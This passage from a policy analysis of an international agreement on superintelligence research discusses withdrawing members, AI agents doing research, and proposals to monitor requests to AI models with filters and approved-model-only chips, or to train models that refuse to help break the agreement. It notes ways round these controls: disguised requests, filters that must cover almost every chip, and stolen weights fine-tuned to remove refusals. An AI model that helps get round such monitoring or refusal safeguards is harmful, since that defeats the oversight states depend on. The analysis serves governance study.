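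Members that withdraw present a similar problem. The draft requires a departing state to give up or disable its large groups of chips, but the state's researchers would still know what they learned while it was a member, including anything they saw as auditors in other countries' labs.

### If AI replaces the researchers

The clauses on interviews and jobs rest on the assumption that research depends on a small number of people. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious that existing models could do research that would advance superintelligence much. That assessment looks doubtful now that OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

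Scher proposes monitoring the models as well. Inspectors could use automatic filters to detect prohibited research in requests to AI systems, or allow chips to run only approved models. Monitoring software also raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so the filters would have to cover almost every chip. Users might also disguise their requests.

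Scher and Thiergart suggest building models that refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. The approach would also depend on labs keeping the weights secure, because a departing employee could take a copy and try to train out the refusals.
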